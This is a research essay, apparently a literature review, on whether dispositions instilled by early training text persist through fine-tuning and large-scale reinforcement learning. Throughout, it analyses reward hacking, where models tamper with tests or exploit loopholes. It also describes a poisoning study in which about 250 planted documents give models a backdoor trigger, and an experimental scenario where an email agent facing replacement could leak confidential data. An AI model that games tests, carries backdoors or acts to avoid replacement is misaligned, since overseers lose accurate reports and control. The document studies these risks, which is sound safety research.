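Research on forgetting gives more direct evidence about whether size protects what a model learned in pretraining, although it deals with knowledge and skills, not conduct. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text and measured how much worse they became at predicting general web text. Apart from a small constant, the increase in loss followed

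forgetting ∝ D^β / N^α,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens. For computer code, α was 0.61 and β was 0.33. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore forgets about a quarter as much, while ten times as much fine-tuning data roughly doubles forgetting. The two effects cancel when D grows by a factor of 10^(0.61/0.33), or about 70, for every tenfold increase in N. For mathematical text the factor is about 48.

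This is the best quantitative support for the view that larger models retain more of their early learning, and it suggests that the amount of later training would have to grow much faster than model size to cancel the benefit. But the fine-tuning sets had at most 30 million tokens, and the experiments didn't use reinforcement learning. The training recipe could also matter more than model size. In the fitted formula for mathematical text, replacing 1% of the fine-tuning data with pretraining text reduces forgetting as much as making the model 92 times larger.

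In released models the pattern is less regular. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models before and after various kinds of post-training, counting the questions each model got right before and wrong afterwards. Larger models generally forgot less during instruction tuning. But in the case closest to frontier practice, when instruction-tuned models went through large amounts of reasoning training, no single factor, including size, explained how much they forgot. Harmon and colleagues also list an earlier study by Luo and others that found the opposite trend, with larger models forgetting more.

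More pretraining tokens may make a model more fragile. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining, and the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse on several benchmarks than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. In much smaller models, they found that the same amount of random noise in the parameters did more damage the longer pretraining had lasted. They saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, perhaps because it had far fewer tokens per parameter. The persistence experiments used even fewer tokens per parameter, so they can't show whether heavily pretrained models lose early dispositions more easily.

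The effect of model size can depend on what researchers measure. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, pretrained models on nine data mixtures and checked how well scores before fine-tuning predicted scores afterwards. For accuracy, the average correlation rose from 0.49 at 240 million parameters to 0.59 at 1 billion. For the probability that models gave to their chosen answers, it fell from 0.66 to 0.41. The persistence of a disposition could therefore appear to grow with model size in a test that counts choices but shrink in one based on probabilities.

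### A fixed number of documents or a fixed share

Tice and colleagues used synthetic documents that averaged about 740 tokens. It is unclear whether a developer with a corpus 60 times as large as theirs would need 60 times as many such documents.

| Pretraining corpus | Tokens needed for a 1% share | Documents needed | Share if the developer adds only 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion (Tice and colleagues) | 5 billion | 7 million | 1% |
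| 5.9 trillion (Olmo 3) | 59 billion | 80 million | 0.085% |
| 15 trillion (Llama-3-8B) | 150 billion | 200 million | 0.033% |
| 30 trillion (illustrative) | 300 billion | 400 million | 0.017% |

A 1% share of 30 trillion tokens would be 300 billion tokens, more than half the size of Tice and colleagues' entire pretraining corpus. Developers already generate synthetic text on a large scale, so producing that much could be possible, but a fixed amount that didn't grow with the corpus would be far cheaper.

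A roughly fixed number of documents can teach some narrow habits to models of very different sizes. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. About 250 planted documents taught models of every size to write gibberish after a particular trigger phrase, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. However, when the researchers taught another model a similar habit and continued training it on clean text, the habit slowly weakened, so the number of documents needed to teach a habit may not be enough to make it last.

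An assistant's character is also harder to isolate than a trigger phrase. Ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger, so little in the corpus competes with the planted documents, but web text mentions AIs often. Tice and colleagues' word filter flagged about 46 billion of their 500 billion tokens, roughly nine times the amount of text they added about good conduct. If the same 5 billion tokens were added to a 30-trillion-token corpus, the ratio would be about 560 to 1. The filter was broad and caught a lot of text unrelated to how AIs behave, but the relevant text would probably grow in similar proportion. I therefore expect the added text's share of the corpus to matter more for character than for a trigger.

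There may also be a minimum share of the training text below which a model learns almost nothing from the material. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text. When the biographies made up a fifth of the training text, a model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Above about 30%, it began to learn them. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, which a model uses where it reduces the loss most. At a low share, learning the biographies reduces the loss too little. The threshold falls as models grow, so a large model can learn from a share that is too low for a small one. One general tendency would probably take up much less capacity than hundreds of thousands of biographies, so the thresholds for conduct could be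 far lower.

A developer could need far fewer documents by adding them late. One percent of Olmo 3's 100-billion-token midtraining is a billion tokens, however large the main corpus is. But in Tice and colleagues' experiment, documents added late lost more of their effect during post-training. Tice and colleagues leave open how the required amount changes with scale.

### Abilities that small models lack

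Larger models also learn more from reward. *Ring-Zero* applied the same reinforcement learning to models with 104 billion and a trillion parameters. The larger one scored 89% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, after 3,600 steps, while the smaller one reached 72% after 5,200. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that larger models learn more from the same data and computation, though the advantage levels off as models grow. The same number of steps may therefore be a larger effective dose for a larger model. If the reward favours conduct that conflicts with the early text, a larger model could lose that text's influence faster.

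A model's ability also limits which behaviors reward can reinforce. Suppose a model can earn reward by cheating on a task that it can't solve honestly, and that it makes eight attempts. If it finds the cheat once in a thousand attempts, there is a 0.8% chance that any of the eight succeeds, and training will almost never reinforce cheating. If it finds the cheat once in ten, the chance is 57%. A small model could therefore behave well through a long run only because it was never able to cheat, while a larger model with the same early disposition could learn to cheat.

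Some of the dispositions that matter most may not exist in small models. Strategic deception requires a model to track what others believe and carry out a plan over many steps, and it may also require the model to recognise when it is being tested. A 7-billion-parameter model can choose the honest option in a question about deception, but it is not giving up a deception it could have carried out. Minder and colleagues say that testing their method on strategic deception or on long tasks with tools would require more capable models.

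Early text might still shape these abilities when they appear, if the model has learned a value general enough to extend to new situations. Or the model might acquire its habits during the reinforcement learning that teaches it to plan and use tools. Experiments on small models can't distinguish these possibilities, even with a perfect retention ratio, because the conduct in question appears only once a model has the abilities.

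## How much reinforcement learning frontier models receive, and how to count it

The experiments on models pretrained from scratch ended with fine-tuning or preference training, whereas a frontier model may undergo weeks of reinforcement learning. The size of this gap depends on the unit of measurement. A run that uses an enormous amount of processor time can involve a modest number of weight updates and very little information from rewards.

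### Counting what goes into a run

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a run performs, but developers more often report GPU-hours, the number of processors multiplied by the hours they run. In reinforcement learning, most of that time is spent generating attempts, which doesn't change the model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes runs on 80 processors, of which 64 only generated attempts and 16 updated the weights. The proportions were similar for Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection with 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active per token. The *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) gives up to 8,576 processors for generation and 1,920 for training.

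Generation also leaves more of each processor idle than pretraining does. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, assumes reinforcement learning achieves 5–20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. So a GPU usually performs fewer operations per hour in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, and only some of those operations go into changing the weights.

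Tokens are the natural unit for fine-tuning, where every token of a reply has its own target. In reinforcement learning, all the tokens in an attempt typically share one advantage, so a single result can make 10,000 tokens more or less probable. Each update in Khatri and colleagues' standard set-up used 768 attempts of up to 14,000 tokens each, which gives up to nearly 11 million tokens but at most 768 results. Token counts are also harder to interpret in agentic tasks, where much of the text is files and tool output that the model reads but doesn't learn to write.

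Update steps vary in size. Khatri and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for supervised fine-tuning and 5 × 10⁻⁷, 60 times lower, for reinforcement learning. Steps also take more compute as a run goes on if the attempts get longer, as they did in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026).

A count of attempts is more concrete, but a model learns more from some attempts than from others. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes training agents to research a question and write a report, using detailed scoring criteria. After 140 updates, its agent matched the average score that an earlier system, DR Tulu, had reached after 1,900. DR Tulu used 13.6 times as many updates but only 6.8 times as many attempts. A model learns nothing from some attempts, such as those the run discards for taking too long.

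The information in the rewards is a stricter measure. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A pass-or-fail reward carries 1 bit when the probability of passing, p, is 0.5, but only 0.08 bits when p is 0.01. Beam's main training jobs processed more than 80 million attempts, and 80 million pass-or-fail rewards would carry at most 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. A fine-tuning token also carries 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, so 80 million such tokens would match that maximum while making up only a fiftieth of Tice and colleagues' fine-tuning set.

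Rewards can affect a model substantially even if they carry little information. Every reward bears on which behavior succeeds, whereas most of the information in fine-tuning text concerns facts and wording. Reversing a single tendency may take very little information. Baines and colleagues found that 164 conflicting examples overturned a motive from midtraining.

### Measuring how far the model moves

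The other approach is to measure the change that training produced. KL divergence measures how differently two models write. If π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning and π is the model after it,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)],

where x is a prompt, y is a reply that the trained model writes to it, and E is the average over many such pairs. The divergence is zero if the two models write identically on those prompts, and it grows as the trained model writes replies that were improbable under the starting model.

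The result depends on the choice of prompts, and an average can hide the change that matters most. Suppose a coding model could tamper with a test at one point in a task. Before training it leaves the test alone 99% of the time, and afterwards 50% of the time. With natural logarithms, the divergence at that decision is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.6 nats.

Spread over an attempt of 10,000 tokens, this is 0.00016 nats per token. In Beam's run, the copies of the model that generated attempts lagged slightly behind the copy being trained, and the median mismatch from this lag alone was 0.00022 nats per token. A drastic change in behavior could therefore be smaller, per token, than the routine noise of a training run.

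Some recipes penalise KL divergence to keep the model close to its starting point. Khatri and colleagues' baseline omits this penalty, and they cite reports of other large runs that do the same. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective directly limits how far the model can move from its original way of writing.

Researchers can also measure the change in the weights, for example as ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖ / ‖θ₀‖, where θ₀ and θ₁ are all the parameters before and after training. This needs no prompts, but the effect of a change can also depend on its direction. A small change may alter how the model treats its users even when a larger change in a different direction would have no visible effect.

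### The gap in numbers

Tice and colleagues used about 4 billion tokens for fine-tuning after 550 billion for base training, a ratio of 0.7%. The ratio of compute was similar, because supervised training takes about the same compute per token at both stages. Preference training on 270,000 pairs of replies added little compute.

This dose was not unusually small for 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training, about 0.2% of the roughly 2.66 million for pretraining. That figure leaves out the compute used for the separate reasoning models from which DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, transferred abilities to V3 during post-training.

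The share then rose quickly. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours to learn reasoning through reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost.

Beam's reinforcement learning used about 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as its pretraining. Pretraining took just under four weeks on 6,144 GPUs, and reinforcement learning took four weeks on about 10,500 of the same type. The table below compares the 1.7 ratio with Tice and colleagues' 0.7%. The middle row assumes that Beam's reinforcement learning ran at 5% to 20% of peak speed, Epoch AI's range, and that pretraining ran at the 21% Reflection reports.

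| What we count | Beam's reinforcement learning as a share of its pretraining | Multiple of Tice and colleagues' 0.7% |
|---|---|---|
| All GPU-hours | 170% | about 235 |
| Estimated operations | 40–160% | about 55–225 |
| GPU-hours of the processors that update weights | 31% | about 45 |

These figures are rough because the run may not have used all its processors throughout, but even the smallest is more than 40 times the dose in the persistence experiment. The gap is wider in absolute terms because Beam was a much larger project. Its reinforcement learning took about 7 million GPU-hours, or 350 times the 20,000 that Tice and colleagues needed for a complete run, and it used newer processors.

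Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, so the gap in reinforcement learning alone can't be expressed as a multiple. The table also counts an hour of fine-tuning as equal to an hour of reinforcement learning, although the effect of either on a disposition depends on what the training rewards.

Less is known about closed models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that, until recently, most language models received about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. It argues that OpenAI built GPT-5 by expanding post-training on a smaller model than GPT-4.5. It also cites an estimate that developers can increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, post-training growing at that rate would match an unchanged pretraining budget in eight months. Epoch AI did not expect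 such growth to last much more than a year.

These are estimates from outside the companies. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement-learning compute rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, with a similar jump between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. These relative increases don't give the absolute dose, and the paper notes that OpenAI released no details of how it trained o1. Closed labs generally don't publish how many GPU-hours of reinforcement learning a model received, how many attempts it made, which tasks it trained on, or how far training moved it from its starting point. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the calculation above for the current Claude, GPT or Gemini models.

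### When the released model is a student

Even a complete count of the compute may not give the released model's dose, because the model that went through reinforcement learning may not be the one released. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), separate specialist models go through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, each in its own field. DeepSeek then combines them by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own attempts and learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each token. This step replaced the mixed round of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for V3.2.

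Reflection built Beam in a similar way from two experts. The agentic expert learned mathematics, coding and other agentic tasks in the four-week run, and the alignment expert learned helpfulness, safety and conversation. Beam itself started from the midtrained model rather than from either expert. It was fine-tuned on data that included examples written by both experts, and then learned from the experts' probabilities with no reward of its own. The agentic expert supervised all the coding and mathematics, and the alignment expert supervised all the safety prompts and ordinary conversation.

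So the longest part of the training never acted directly on the weights of the released model. If early text had given the midtrained model a good disposition, the student would start with it, even if the agentic expert had lost it. But the student would then learn to imitate the agentic expert on coding and similar tasks, and might pick up the expert's conduct there. Reflection tested the student on prompts that combined the two teachers' areas and found that its reasoning held up. However, while building these prompts, the team found that models sometimes needed strong cues before they showed the behaviour associated with the alignment expert. A persistence test that uses only conversation could miss a change that appears in agentic work.

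Distillation also makes it unclear how to count a model's reinforcement learning. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include that of a larger model that generated its data, and the same question applies to a teacher's reinforcement learning. Beam's student had a very large dose if we count its teachers' training, but none if we count only reward-based updates to its own weights.

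### What more reinforcement learning achieves

Returns matter here because they influence how much reinforcement learning developers will choose to do. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance grows with compute, mostly on mathematics problems and with an 8-billion-parameter model. They describe the growth with an S-shaped curve,

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

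R(C) is the average success rate on held-out problems after compute C, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

The longest run had 7,400 updates and used 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half closely, with A at 0.645 and B at 1.7. With that value of B, a model has made 50% of its total gain at C_mid, 91% at four times that compute and 98% at ten times. Late in such a run, the score may barely change while the weights continue to change, since any problem the model solves only some of the time still produces updates. The gain in reward is therefore a poor measure of how much training an early disposition has gone through.

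The ceiling depends on the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues computed the network's final layer with greater numerical precision, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. In runs with small batches, the model kept improving on held-out problems from the training collection but stopped improving on other benchmarks. The curve can't always predict performance on other benchmarks, so we shouldn't expect it to predict conduct.

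Shorter runs may not reveal a ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute both fit the observed range well. Reflection saw no sign of a plateau in Beam's scores during its four weeks of training.

New tasks may explain why Beam kept improving. Khatri and colleagues' curve assumes fixed training data, whereas Reflection drew on nearly a million tasks, changed the mixture five times and added harder software problems late in the run. On a smaller scale, the agent in *DEEPRUBRIC* stopped improving after about one pass through 9,000 training examples, but improved further when the pool grew to 18,000. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports using an ordinary training algorithm and credits essentially all of the model's post-training gains to larger, more varied and more easily checked sets of tasks. A persistence experiment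 that made a thousand passes through one set of mathematics problems might use as much compute as a frontier run, but it would train the model in a narrower range of situations.

Estimates differ on how much compute further gains will require. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute, and expects increases on that scale to become impractical soon. If so, the dose of reinforcement learning can't keep growing as it did when it started from almost nothing.

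Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the estimate rests on a few points read off OpenAI's charts, which have no numbers on the compute axis, and that better algorithms can make the curve much steeper. It cites Khatri and colleagues' recipe, which improved more than twice as fast as a standard method. There seems to be too little public data to determine how much reinforcement learning future models will receive.

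### Dividing compute between the two stages

A larger budget may also change the best balance between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They used chess because small models can play it reasonably well and a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic traces that explore possible continuations, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

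Shen and colleagues started reinforcement learning from different pretraining checkpoints for four model sizes and looked for the best split of a given total budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When the budget was small, it was better to use nearly all of it for pretraining, because a weak model gained too little from reinforcement learning. Further pretraining helped less as the budget grew, and for the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%.

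Reinforcement learning raised the share of puzzles that models solved in a single attempt. For the larger models, it did little to raise the share solved at least once in 16 attempts, and sometimes slightly lowered it. More pretraining was often a better way to raise that share.

Longer pretraining also made reinforcement learning more effective. Over the range that Shen and colleagues tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised the score by a roughly constant amount, and this amount was larger for models pretrained on more tokens. They found the same tendency in a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

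If this holds at frontier scale, an experiment can't reproduce frontier conditions just by keeping the ratio between the stages constant as compute grows. The share of reinforcement learning should rise with the compute budget, and each unit of it should improve performance more. But these models are very different from a frontier assistant. Their vocabulary has 81 tokens, they reason in chess moves, and they have no character that training could preserve or erode. The experiment is therefore evidence about how developers might best allocate compute, but not about how that allocation affects a model's dispositions.

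### A dose-response experiment with fine-tuning

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of later training while keeping the early intervention fixed. Its method trains a base model on synthetic documents that discuss the model's spec, a text that sets out how the model should behave and why. It then fine-tunes the model on example conversations. The documents are meant to supply the principle that the examples illustrate, since the examples alone leave it open.

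For example, one version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a general liking for affordable things. Another was trained on documents that attributed the same preferences to pro-American values. Both then went through identical fine-tuning on conversations that expressed the preferences. Afterward, the first version preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

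The main experiment tested 32-billion-parameter Qwen models in a scenario where the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by harmful means such as leaking confidential data. The midtraining documents totaled 41 million tokens. Li and colleagues then varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. When the examples contained only replies, the models with midtraining did better than those without it at every number of examples tested.

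With such examples, midtraining on the documents reduced the fine-tuning data needed for a comparable result by a factor of about 40 for Qwen2.5-32B, the older of the two models, and about 60 for Qwen3-32B. The largest dose of fine-tuning data was only 64 times the smallest, so a 60-fold reduction means that the model with midtraining did about as well on close to the smallest dose as the model without it did on the largest.

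When the fine-tuning examples also included written-out reasoning, the saving for Qwen3-32B fell to about tenfold. At the largest doses, models with and without midtraining both approached zero misaligned actions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that midtraining's benefit might therefore not last through large amounts of reasoning post-training.

This convergence is ambiguous because the test was saturated. The two models might have become equally safe, or the test might have missed a remaining difference. Suppose the true rates of harmful action were 1% without midtraining and 0.2% with it. In 300 trials per model, we would expect three harmful actions without midtraining and perhaps one or none with it, a gap that could easily be chance. Yet a fivefold difference would matter a great deal in a model with millions of users. A harder test could distinguish the two possibilities, as could more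 training runs, since the dose comparison used a single random seed. In either case, the control caught up while the treated model remained safe, so the result is not evidence of erosion.

The experiment also covers only supervised fine-tuning, and its largest dose had less than 4% as many conversations as Tice and colleagues used. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated the same spec that the documents explained, so a larger dose gave the control more chances to learn the conduct that the treated model had learned in midtraining. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks may not teach that conduct, so a larger dose of it need not bring the control closer to the treated model.

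## When reward changes a disposition and when it does not

Fine-tuning moves a model towards the behaviour shown in its examples, whereas reinforcement learning moves it towards behaviour that scores well. How reinforcement learning affects a disposition therefore depends on whether acting on it brings more or less reward than the alternatives.

### What one update does

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses policy gradient methods. The model samples attempts, a program scores them, and the update makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

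At each choice, the network computes a number for every option, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. After an attempt, the logit of the chosen option changes by

Δz = η(1 − P)A,

where η is the learning rate, P is the probability the model had given that option, and A is the advantage. As *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) shows, the other options move the opposite way, so the changes sum to zero. Rewarding a choice the model makes 99% of the time barely changes anything, because 1 − P is only 0.01. A surprising choice that succeeds gets a much larger push, but the model rarely makes one.

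Fine-tuning can teach a model to write something it would never have written. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) points out that in RLVR, even the wrong solutions come from the model itself. Reward can therefore directly reinforce only what the model already tries at least occasionally.

### Reward that opposes, ignores or favours a disposition

Let d be the average extra reward that a bad behaviour earns over the good alternative in the same task. The reward opposes the good disposition if d is positive, is neutral if d is zero, and favours it if d is negative. For example, when a maths grader checks only the final answer, the reward is neutral on whether the model would leak confidential data. When the model can edit the tests in a coding task, the reward may oppose honesty, but it favours honesty if the developer detects tampering and gives it a score of zero.

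Reward can favor tampering even when honest and dishonest passes are rewarded equally. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task. It tampers with the tests once and passes, and it works honestly the other 99 times and passes nine times. The average reward is 1 for tampering and about 0.09 for honest work, so d is about 0.91. If training kept only the passing attempts, in their current proportions, tampering would rise from 1% to 10%. But if honest attempts passed 90% of the time, d would be only 0.1. So the pressure to cheat is strongest on tasks that the model can't yet do honestly.

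Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, analyse training that rewards success and penalises KL divergence from the starting model. They show that if success and safety are statistically independent among the starting model's attempts, the best policy under this objective is exactly as safe as the starting model. If they are correlated, the covariance between safety and an exponential function of success limits how far safety can change. Success and safety are correlated in the tampering example, so the guarantee of unchanged safety doesn't apply.

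Cho and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters after RLVR on mathematics or code. On five sets of harmful prompts, the models were about as safe as before or safer. The team's own training runs used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and stopped early. This is evidence that a modest dose of reward that is roughly neutral towards refusal does little harm to a model's refusals, but the experiments didn't test reward that opposes the disposition.

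Even when d is zero, a disposition can drift. In a small group of attempts, the polite ones may happen to be correct more often, and the update will then make politeness slightly more likely. These chance effects cancel on average, but not in every run.

### An idealised model of the odds

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, can show how much a better starting point helps when reward favours bad behaviour. In every task, the language model behaves badly with probability p and well otherwise, and bad behaviour earns d more reward than good behaviour. The log-odds of bad behaviour are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p is 50% and negative below that.

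With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy takes the original probability of each attempt, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives this result. When we divide the probability of bad behaviour by that of good behaviour, the rescaling cancels:

log-odds after training = log-odds before + d/β.

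The natural policy gradient, a variant that adjusts each step for how strongly the parameters affect the output, gives the same form without a penalty. In *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024), each step changes the logarithm of an option's probability by the step size times its advantage, minus a constant shared by all the options. The constant cancels in the odds, so each step adds the step size times d to the log-odds. The dose is therefore 1/β with a penalty, or the step size times the number of steps without one, and not GPU-hours.

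For starting points, we can borrow the rates of misaligned choices that Tice and colleagues measured before post-training, 45% for the control and 9% for the treated model. Reaching 90% bad behaviour takes

(ln 9 − ln(0.45/0.55)) / d ≈ 2.40/d

units of training from 45%, and 4.51/d from 9%. The better starting point holds out for less than twice as long. The table follows both models as the dose grows.

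| Dose × d | Control, bad behaviour | Treated model, bad behaviour | Difference | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 9% | 36 points | 1 |
| 1 | 69% | 21% | 48 points | 1.33 |
| 2 | 86% | 42% | 44 points | 1.21 |
| 3 | 94% | 67% | 28 points | 0.77 |
| 4 | 98% | 84% | 13 points | 0.37 |
| 6 | 99.7% | 98% | 2 points | 0.06 |

The difference grows before it collapses. Researchers who stopped after one or two units would measure a retention ratio above 1 and might conclude that the early text had a very durable effect, even though the treated model was already getting much worse.

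The "less than twice" figure depends on the choice of 90% as the threshold. Reaching 50% takes 0.20/d units of training from the control's starting point and 2.31/d from the treated model's, more than eleven times as much. The difference between the two doses is 2.11/d whatever the threshold. In this model, the early text is therefore equivalent to a fixed amount of training, which is large compared with a short run and small compared with a long one. The same is true when reward favours good conduct, where the control takes 2.11/|d| units to improve to the 9% at which the treated model began.

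Under the plain policy gradient, rare behaviour increases more slowly at first. Averaged over attempts, each step changes the log-odds by 2η p(1 − p)d, so a model at 9% initially moves about a third as fast as one at 45%. Reaching 90% takes about 7.0/d units from 45%, 14/d from 9% and 61/d from 1%. A very low starting rate would delay the change much longer than under the natural gradient, where reaching 90% from 1% takes 6.8/d.

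### How well the model fits real runs

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that how often a model exploited loopholes at the start of training was a poor guide to its later behavior. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems that contained loopholes, in 325 runs that averaged about 230 updates and 59,000 attempts each. They recorded the first step at which at least half the attempts exploited a loophole, which is a form of reward hacking. A model that hacked more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point.

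Hacking also took over sooner when the model made more attempts per problem and when the problems went from easy to hard. Deng and colleagues roughly doubled the time before hacking took over by putting the same problems in a better order. Results varied even between runs with identical training setups.

Like the log-odds model, their own simulator starts from the logits of each behaviour on each problem and adds changes to them. These changes depend on which attempts the model happens to make. Unlike the idealised model, the simulator also lets results on one problem change behaviour on others. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, they predicted the median takeover time for new recipes with the larger model, with an average error of about 11%. Adding to logits therefore seems to describe these runs reasonably well, but adding a single constant d does not.

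A model can also be close to changing without showing it in its behavior. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracked how often a model hacked and how it scored on a separate probe meant to detect the precursors of hacking. Some versions of the model hacked in under 5% of attempts but scored high on the probe, and 20 steps later their rate was 37%. Versions that hacked 15–30% of the time but scored low on the probe reached only 25%. Two models with the same score on a behavioral test may therefore respond very differently to the same reward.

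### Behaviour too rare to be rewarded

In the idealised model, bad behaviour that starts at a probability of one in a million would reach 90% after 16/d units, less than seven times the dose needed from 45%. This assumes that training can compare what every option would earn. A real run learns only from the options it samples, so the idealised model can fail when the behaviour starts out this rare.

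A one-in-a-million behaviour has about a 10% chance of appearing at all in 100,000 attempts, but is expected to appear 100 times in 100 million. A good disposition could therefore hold throughout a short run and fail in a run a thousand times longer, with the same tasks and rewards. The natural-gradient update never reduces a probability to zero, as *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) notes, so the behaviour remains possible however long it goes unseen.

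Early text may be most valuable here. If it lowers the rate of a bad behaviour from one in 10,000 to one in a million, it adds only 4.6/d units to the training needed with exact updates. With sampling, it raises the expected wait for the first occurrence from 10,000 attempts to a million. But in a run like Beam's, with more than 80 million attempts, a one-in-a-million behaviour would still appear about 80 times if every attempt gave an opportunity for it.

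The persistence experiments provide little evidence about such rates, because a test with a few thousand questions cannot distinguish one in 10,000 from one in a million. Tice and colleagues measured a rate of 9%. At that rate, a group of eight attempts would include at least one bad attempt more than half the time, so waiting for one to appear would hardly delay the effect of an opposing reward.

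To spread, the behaviour must be sampled and then score better than other attempts in its group. If it is the only success out of eight, its advantage is about +2.6 under the usual formula, but the advantage is much smaller if honest attempts also succeed. Honest attempts rarely succeed on hard tasks, which is another reason those tasks are the most dangerous.

Reinforcement learning can also make rare behaviours rarer. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, counted the questions that models could answer correctly at least once in a fixed number of tries, before and after RLVR. RLVR removed more questions from this count than it added. The same narrowing might remove a rare bad behaviour before it is rewarded, or a good alternative that the model would later need.

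### Indirect change

The model of the odds treats each behaviour as if it could be adjusted separately. In a real network, the same parameters help to solve equations, choose tools and answer a worried user. An update that makes one kind of attempt more likely can therefore change replies to prompts that never appear in training, so a disposition can change even when the reward doesn't depend on it. Cho and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the best policy for each prompt, not the side effects of changing shared parameters.

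Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning updated nearly all the weight matrices in the models they examined. Most individual weights within each matrix stayed the same, but the updates to the rest spanned almost every direction in which the matrix could change. The study therefore found no obvious region where an early disposition would be protected from these updates.

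The persona selection model predicts that rewarding tampering also raises the probability of personas who would tamper, and such personas may behave badly elsewhere too. An opposing reward on one narrow task would then do more damage than the log-odds of that task suggest. Likewise, rewarding honest work might improve conduct in situations that training never covered. Experiments in which reinforcement learning changed broader conduct provide more direct evidence.

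### How close training stays to its starting point

Several findings suggest that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting of what a model already knows. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. They then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following. At similar performance on the new task, the model trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all its old abilities, while the fine-tuned model lost a good deal. The reinforcement learning used a single pass through the data and no KL penalty.

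Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own current attempts. A simplified method that learned only from correct attempts stayed as close to the starting model as the full algorithm did. A method that penalised wrong attempts from another model drifted as far as ordinary fine-tuning. In a toy experiment with images of digits, fine-tuning on answers chosen to be as close as possible to the starting model's own caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

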